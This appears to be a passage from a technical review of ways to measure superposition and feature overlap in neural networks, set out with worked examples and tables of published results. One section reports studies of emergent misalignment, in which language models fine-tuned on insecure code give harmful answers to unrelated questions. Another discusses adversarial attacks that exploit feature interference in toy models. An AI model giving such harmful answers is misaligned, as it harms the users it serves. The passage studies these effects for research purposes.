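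Bereska and colleagues did not test weight overlap. Scaling the dictionary vectors to length 1 would avoid the problem with lengths, but it would give unused vectors the same weight as used ones. The result would also depend on the size of the dictionary. In five dimensions, the lowest possible weight overlap for vectors of length 1 is 60 with 20 vectors and 280 with 40.

The entropy-based count also depends on the dictionary, though less directly. In networks with 64 neurons trained on a simple logical task, when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty, it kept growing because the autoencoder split features into smaller ones. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only when the autoencoders have the same settings. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 dictionary features were active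 at least once, but the entropy-based count was 5,600.

#### Different conclusions about training

The entropy-based count can show that a network is not using superposition. Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. The count was about 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When they reduced the dimensions below these counts, the networks lost accuracy instead of packing in more features per dimension. A likely reason is that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so interference would be constant.

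Adversarial training affected the count in a more complicated way than it affected the norm-based count in toy models. In image classifiers, the count rose by up to 100% on two-class tasks but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. The toy experiments differed in both task and measure, so the comparison does not show which caused the disagreement.

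#### Features that are active together

F is based on each feature's total use, so it does not show which features are active at the same time. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes *effective interference*, which combines the geometry of a sparse autoencoder's features with how they are used together. This measure is based on the contributions pairs of features make to the autoencoder's reconstruction.

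In the games set, "heads" and "tails" contribute 2 of the 3.5 units of weight overlap. But they would not interfere in a model that tracks a single coin toss, because a coin never lands on both sides.

### Overlap between gradients

A measure can also start from the whole network instead of one layer's vectors. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, use the table J(x) of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. They average JᵀJ over many inputs and take the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

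gradient overlap = ‖E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)]‖_F.

An off-diagonal entry of this average is large if small changes to two inputs have similar effects on the outputs. In the toy model, J is the Gram matrix G with the rows of inactive outputs set to zero. The average is therefore G D G, where the diagonal matrix D contains the share of input vectors on which each output is active.

Suppose each input has one positive feature, all features are equally common and there are no offsets. The gradient overlap is 1.02 for the games set, 1.72 for the copied-coin set and 3.45 for the umbrella set. It is higher for the copied-coin set than for the games set because "heads" also activates the output for "tails" in the copied-coin set. The umbrella set scores highest because every active feature also activates the outputs of its two neighbours. If all values are 1, an offset of −0.45 stops the neighbours' outputs from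 activating and lowers the umbrella set's score to 1.15 without changing any angle.

The score includes the diagonal entries, so it is nonzero even without interference. Five perpendicular unit vectors would score 0.45. Doubling the length of every vector multiplies the score by 16 if the same outputs remain active. Sun and colleagues state that the score does not count features.

Gradient overlap was compared with loss in toy networks with 1,000 features and two dimensions, trained on between 3 and 40,000 examples. Gradient overlap and test loss both peaked at 500 examples, with a correlation of 0.98. With 40,000 examples, however, always outputting the average training example gave a slightly lower loss (0.9924) than the network did (0.9932). A constant output has a gradient overlap of zero, so a low score does not show that a network has learned to separate its features.

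Sun and colleagues also trained small language models with 152 combinations of depth, width and parameter budget. Among models with the same number of parameters, the correlation between gradient overlap and loss was at least 0.95 for every budget from 10 to 50 million parameters, but it was −0.19 at 1 million and −0.06 at 1.6 million.

This is a stronger association with loss than any reported for weight overlap at a fixed model size, but it may have little to do with superposition. Sun and colleagues explain it with linear regression, which has no hidden features. When a regression fits noise in its training data, its coefficients grow, which increases both its error and its gradients. When the data has no noise but too few examples, the relationship reverses, because larger coefficients then mean the regression has learned more of the true signal.

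### Features recovered per dimension

The packing degree, which Shi and colleagues define in their survey, is a precise version of superposition density:

κ = (1/m) × the size of the largest set of features that a single decoder can recover.

Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and the decoder must explain at least a fraction 1 − ε of each feature's variance. One must specify the error ε, the distribution of feature values and the permitted type of decoder.

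Suppose each feature in the example is independently 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. If any decoder is allowed and ε is 0.1, all five features of the games set are recoverable and κ is 1.67, as it is for the umbrella set. In the copied-coin set, no decoder explains more than half the variance of "heads" or "tails", so only the three hand-game features count and κ is 1.

With a linear decoder, none of the three sets reaches the 90% accuracy required by ε = 0.1, so κ is 0 for all of them. The ranking changes at ε = 0.45, which requires only 55%. The best linear readout explains 60% of the variance of every umbrella feature. In the games set, it explains 67% for the hand-game features but only 50% for the coin features. The umbrella set therefore has a κ of 1.67 and the games set a κ of 1, even though the umbrella set has higher weight overlap.

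| | Games | Copied coin | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight overlap | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Largest overlap | 1 | 1 | 0.447 |
| Effective rank | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.96 |
| Welch-normalised overlap | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Norm-based count per dimension | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Entropy-based count per dimension, with a perfect autoencoder | 1.67 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| Gradient overlap, without offsets | 1.02 | 1.72 | 3.45 |
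| Packing degree, any decoder, ε = 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Packing degree, linear decoder, ε = 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

Shi and colleagues also define a *superposition benefit*, which is the reduction in error compared with the best code that uses only perpendicular vectors. With three dimensions, that code stores three features and predicts the mean value for each of the other two, for a total error of 0.095. With an unrestricted decoder, the umbrella set has no error because all 32 combinations of active features produce different hidden vectors, so its benefit is 0.095. The copied-coin set has a benefit of about 0.047.

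These two measures come closest to what people usually want to know about superposition, but they require a list of the features. Such a list exists for Prieto and colleagues' word experiment but not for a trained language model.

### Shared words

Measures based on activations can also make a neuron appear to store several concepts when it only responds to a single word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about both loans and rivers might store two unrelated concepts, or it might respond only to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) distinguished between these explanations using 407 words with more than one meaning. It compared feed-forward activations for four kinds of sentence pairs, in which the word and its meaning could each be the same or different.

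In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosines were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference as

R = (same word only − same meaning only)/(both the same − both different).

A positive R means that a shared word raises similarity more than a shared meaning does. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as the model drew more on the context.

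Between 18% and 36% of the sparse autoencoder features active for these words responded similarly to both meanings, and a dictionary four times as large had about the same share. One GPT-2 feature responded similarly to both meanings of 232 words. It was active on 47.5% of all inputs, although its automatic label described it as a feature for intensifying words.

It is less clear how much this inflates estimates of superposition. Among inputs containing these ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard score for this effect, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one GPT-2 layer changed category. The average across layers was 10.4%. They regard their correction as conservative.

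#### Could this affect weight overlap?

Calculating weight overlap from an output matrix avoids the same error, because each token has only one row and the two meanings of "bank" never form a pair. But if the model stores these meanings in overlapping directions, weight overlap does not detect that overlap.

Related problems do occur, however, such as the clustering of word forms like "cat", "Cat" and "cats" described earlier. An ambiguous word can also overlap with two unrelated groups. If the row for "bank" lies halfway between perpendicular directions for finance and rivers, its squared cosine with each is 0.5. This may help the model predict "bank" in both contexts, but it adds to weight overlap like any other similarity.

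Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison with input embeddings suggests that much of the word effect is already present in the embeddings. They calculated R from the embeddings alone and got values between 0.71 and 0.89. In the six models that predict the next token, R in the first layer was only 0.02 to 0.10 higher. They interpret this increase as evidence that the models amplify the effect. In GPT-2, though, R had fallen below the embedding value by the second layer.

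One could reduce the problem by grouping tokens that differ only in capitals, spaces or endings and leaving out pairs within a group, but similarities in meaning would remain. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that older theories of distributed representation treated such similarities as an advantage, because related features should have related vectors. Weight overlap cannot distinguish these similarities from those that exist only because space is limited.

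### What each measure needs and misses

| Measure | Needs | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weight overlap | feature vectors | signs, feature use, which features overlap |
| Largest overlap | feature vectors and a search over pairs | everything except the worst pair |
| Effective rank | feature vectors | angles between individual features |
| Welch-normalised overlap | feature vectors and an estimate of the dimensions used | the same as weight overlap |
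| Frame-operator spectrum | feature vectors | signs, and separate groups with equal eigenvalues |
| Norm-based count | feature vectors with meaningful lengths | all angles |
| Entropy-based count | activations and a trained sparse autoencoder | which features are active together |
| Effective interference | activations and a trained sparse autoencoder | features that the autoencoder does not find |
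| Gradient overlap | the whole network and sample inputs | the number of features, and the difference between strong responses and shared ones |
| Packing degree | known features, their distribution and a chosen type of decoder | whether the network uses the features it stores |

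## Does overlap predict interference in what a model does?

Overlap between two feature vectors affects a model's output only under further conditions. To a first approximation, the overlap between features i and j lets an active feature j change an output by

x_j (w_i · w_j) g_i,

where g_i is the amount by which the output changes when the reading of feature i rises by one unit. The change is zero if feature j is inactive. It is also zero if the reading of feature i does not matter on that input, or if later layers remove the error. Weight overlap measures only the middle factor.

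*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) points out that sparse features are seldom active on the same input. If two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, both are active on 0.01%. Features in text are not independent, however, so related features are active together more often than this.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) calls a small cosine weak evidence that two directions are independent, and tests independence by intervening on the model's activations. In a model with 1,536 dimensions, two directions linked to the use of information in the prompt had a cosine of 0.146. That is a squared overlap of about 2%, but it is 5.7 standard deviations from the average for random directions. The experimenters added one direction to the activations while removing the other. Across two model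 sizes, the added direction still had a significant effect in three of four tests.

### Interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, apply this distinction to connections between features. A network's weight matrices connect dimensions, so the strength of a connection between two features has to be calculated. Multiplying the vector that the first feature writes by the matrices in between, then taking the inner product with the vector that reads the second feature, gives a *virtual weight*. If many features share a few dimensions, training cannot set all the virtual weights independently, and some features end up connected only because they share dimensions. Olah and colleagues call these connections *interference weights*.

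In the ReLU toy model, the virtual weights are the entries of G. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, 2,000 parameters determine 10,000 virtual weights. Copying each feature to its own output, which is the model's task, requires only the 100 diagonal entries. The off-diagonal entries are interference weights, and the sum of their squares is the raw score described earlier.

The match breaks down when the task connects different features. Olah and colleagues trained a second toy model to reproduce y = ReLU(Ax + v), where the matrix A has non-zero entries off the diagonal. The model had 128 features in 16 dimensions, with separate matrices for writing and reading them. Useful and interference weights now overlapped in size, so a sum of squares would mix them. Shi and colleagues conclude that no size cut-off can separate the two.

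Olah and colleagues discuss defining an interference weight either as the difference between the observed weight and the one an uncompressed network would have, or as a weight whose removal would not raise the loss. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) rebuilt the harder toy model and kept only the virtual weights its method ranked most important. At some settings, the filtered model had a lower loss than the original, so some of the removed weights had been raising the loss.

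The evidence from language models was at first indirect. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model, had found similar patterns in the weights between features and output tokens. When Olah and colleagues trained two toy models from different random starting points, only the useful weights agreed between the two, not the interference weights. The language model's weights showed a comparable pattern across two training runs. Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

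### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a tiny language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured what such connections do in a trained transformer with one layer, 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They obtained features by training a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the feed-forward block from its input. About 331 million virtual weights connect the tokens, positions, features and outputs.

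A weight's *effectiveness* is the size of its effect on the output probabilities, estimated in nats, the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms. If a virtual weight w adds s·w to the score of token j, where s is the activation of its source, then

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)],

where p_j is the predicted probability of token j and E is the average over text. The factor w² is the kind of quantity that the raw score adds up. In a model with tied matrices, the direct connections from tokens to outputs would be entries of G.

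The average in the formula is large only if the source is active on inputs where token j is plausible but not certain. For example, suppose the source is a token that occurs once in every thousand positions, and its weight to token j has size 1. If token j has a probability of 0.3 at those positions, the effectiveness is about 10⁻⁴. If the probability is one in a million, the same weight has an effectiveness of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

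A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in loss from removing it. Helpfulness is positive for a helpful weight and negative for a harmful one.

The word ACETYLCHOLINE illustrates both measures. After the token "IN", the model should predict "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is harmful, since any effect it has makes the predictions worse. However, it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model push the score of "utions" down. Turner and colleagues know of no earlier demonstration of such a weight in a trained transformer.

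The largest weights were sometimes helpful and easy to interpret, as they were for a feature that responds to Chinese text. But for a feature that responds to the ends of European words, the largest weights went to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful.

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights from the whole model, which has a loss of 3.38 nats per token on held-out text.

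| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss, in nats per token |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.070 nats increases perplexity by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones did far more damage. The remaining 15% still came to about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count.

Harmful weights were nearly as common as helpful ones but had much smaller effects. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful, though many of the harmful effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The helpful effects added up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats and the harmful ones to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 13 to 1. The weights with the largest effects were all helpful, and in each family of connections the largest helpful effect was at least ten times the largest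 harmful one.

In this model, large connections that make no sense survived mainly where they rarely affected the output. A larger model may behave similarly. Anthropic researchers earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together over millions of tokens. But nobody has measured helpfulness at that scale, and Turner and colleagues say their measures do not scale well to frontier models.

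### Error correction in later layers

A network that computes with overlapping features has to stop cross-talk from building up from layer to layer. In theory, its later layers should therefore respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in four steps:

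1. They took the residual stream at an early layer, usually the second, for 30 short pieces of text.
2. They rotated the activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed.
3. They measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer.
4. They recorded the angle at which this response passed a threshold.

Small rotations had little effect in any direction. The experiment compared how far one could rotate towards each of two directions, and towards mixtures of them, before the response passed the threshold. If v_1 and v_2 are the components of the change along the two directions, the fitted model makes the response depend on

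c_1|v_1|^p + c_2|v_2|^p,

where c_1 and c_2 allow for different sensitivities. At p = 2, a mixture has the same effect as a single direction once one has adjusted for sensitivity. At p above 2, a mixture has to be larger to have the same effect. A response with p = 2 cannot single out more than m directions, so it could not protect features in superposition.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval |
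|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The matched prompts differed in one concept, as in "He ran home" and "She ran home". Exponents for these directions also stayed above 2 in five models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters from other families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

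To have the same effect as a change along one direction, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. At the median exponent for matched prompts, 2.30, that is only 5% larger. If the same formula held for 1,000 perpendicular directions, which the experiment did not test, the mixture would have to be 57% larger, so cross-talk scattered over many features would do less damage than an equally large error in one feature.

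The true exponents may be higher. In a toy network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 along the exact feature directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the exact ones. They don't rely much on the exact values because the toy network has two layers and an unusual activation function.

They also discuss other explanations for the tolerance of small changes. It could be a general robustness unrelated to correcting interference, or later layers might return unusual activations to the region where activations normally lie, without treating individual features differently. Preliminary searches for directions with a high exponent found some that did not behave like features, so an exponent above 2 does not establish that a direction is a feature.

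If the error-correction account is right, geometric overlap overstates the interference that reaches the output. The experiment does not show by how much, because it adds artificial changes instead of measuring interference between features that the text activates. Some overlap may also need no correction, since Prieto and colleagues found that interference between correlated features can strengthen the right reading.

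### Attacks that activate many features at once

Sparsity protects a network from interference only on ordinary inputs, because an attacker can choose a small change that activates many interfering features together. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 ReLU toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, each at a different level of sparsity. They then altered the inputs by 10% of the inputs' average length.

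As in Elhage and colleagues' experiments, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Networks trained to resist attacks were often more resistant than their number of features per dimension predicted. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice the mean off-diagonal interference of the resistant one. Gorton and Lewis conclude that the overall level of superposition does not fully explain vulnerability, and they conjecture that some patterns of interference make networks more vulnerable than others do.

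Predictions based on the full arrangement of the features have been more precise. In the synthetic experiments of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the attacks an optimiser found had a cosine similarity above 0.92 with those calculated from this arrangement. The share of attacks that also worked on another model rose from 5% to 98% as the two models' arrangements became more alike.

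### Feature distance and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow data, such as code with security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that overlap is a cause. If fine-tuning moves the hidden vector by α along w_a, the direction of an "insecure code" feature, the reading of a harmful feature with direction w_b changes by α(w_a · w_b). Training on one feature would then also strengthen features with similar directions.

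Researchers tested this by using sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features most associated with each of insecure code, secure code and toxic text. They then averaged the highest cosines between the groups. For comparison, the nearest of 100 random directions in Gemma-2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.05 with a given feature.

| Model | Secure–toxic cosine | Insecure–toxic cosine | Misaligned answers after training on secure code | Misaligned answers after training on insecure code |
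|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, the insecure-code features were closer to the toxic ones, and training on insecure code produced more misaligned answers. Incorrect health, career and legal advice showed the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B, with cosines of 0.25 to 0.28 and 297 to 419 misaligned answers.

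Distance was less useful for comparing models. Within the Gemma family, models with a higher cosine gave more misaligned answers, but across all five models the correlation is only 0.03. Llama has by far the highest cosine but gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the others. Gemma-2 2B also gave 56 misaligned answers after training on secure code, although its secure-code features were no closer to the toxic ones than random directions would be.

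Minegishi and colleagues next mixed secure and insecure examples and removed the half closest to the toxic features before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2 2B | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 87 | 62 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 53 |
| Half removed by a language model's danger ratings | 59 | not reported |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 27 |

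Filtering by distance reduced misaligned answers by 34.5% in the smaller model and 56% in the larger one, far more than random removal did. It beat filtering by the language model's ratings by only two answers, and counts of this size would typically vary by seven or eight by chance. But filtering by distance left the model better at predicting insecure code, with a perplexity of 1.76 compared with 1.82.

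This filter compares the hidden vector of each training example with the toxic directions, so it works like a toxicity detector and does not directly test overlap between features. Such a detector could be useful even if the model had enough dimensions to keep its features separate. Insecure-code and toxic features may likewise be close because they share something, such as harmful intent, rather than because dimensions are scarce. Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as primarily correlational, and they have not tested whether moving the features apart reduces misalignment.

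Other accounts of emergent misalignment do not depend on crowding. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds that the general solution is more stable and efficient than one limited to the training topic. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traces the behaviour to features for a "misaligned persona". In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues treat the data, the original model and the training process as joint influences. In their experiments, the more a model's activations on training and test prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. This supports a role for geometry, but the overlap is between activations on particular prompts, not between rows of a weight matrix.

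### Overlap and forgetting

Later training can also weaken features that a network has already learned. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* studied this by training a network on a series of classification tasks, each with its own set of known features. In one version, the network compressed 50 features into nine dimensions. During each new task, it also trained on some examples from earlier tasks.

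The study tracked each feature i's strength R (the length of its vector) and overlap S (the half-scaled score defined earlier). Forgetting is a fall in R over time. In an equation fitted to the training runs, forgetting was fastest when R was low and S was high. Strong features lost little strength even when their overlap was high, and at some strengths, features with more overlap were retained slightly better.

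Combining the two numbers gives the feature's capacity,

C_i = R²/(R² + S).

If S is 1, a feature with strength 1 has half a dimension, while one with strength 0.2 has only 0.04 of a dimension. Features with little capacity are therefore the vulnerable ones. Weight overlap would miss this difference because it ignores strength (R).

The experiment used equally sparse features, and its tasks had no features in common. The terms in the fitted equation varied between runs, but the direction of the main effects was stable. The experiment measured the length of feature vectors, which may not match the loss of accuracy on old tasks.

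### From particular pairs to a whole matrix

Geometry predicted behaviour best in studies of chosen features, and the pairs involved would barely affect a score for the whole matrix. The dictionary for Gemma-2 2B has about 16,000 features, or 134 million pairs. If 100 of these pairs went from perpendicular to an average cosine of 0.209, the value for insecure-code and toxic features, the mean squared overlap would rise by less than 0.04% of its random value. Two models could therefore have almost the same weight overlap but differ greatly in how close their harmful features are to the features that fine-tuning strengthens. The bound on the side effects of interventions has the same limitation.

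A better predictor would weight each squared overlap by how strongly feature j is active on inputs where the reading of feature i affects the output. The effectiveness formula already does this for single connections. Calculating it takes a list of features and a lot of text (about 537 million tokens for the tiny transformer), while calculating the weight overlap of an output matrix takes neither.
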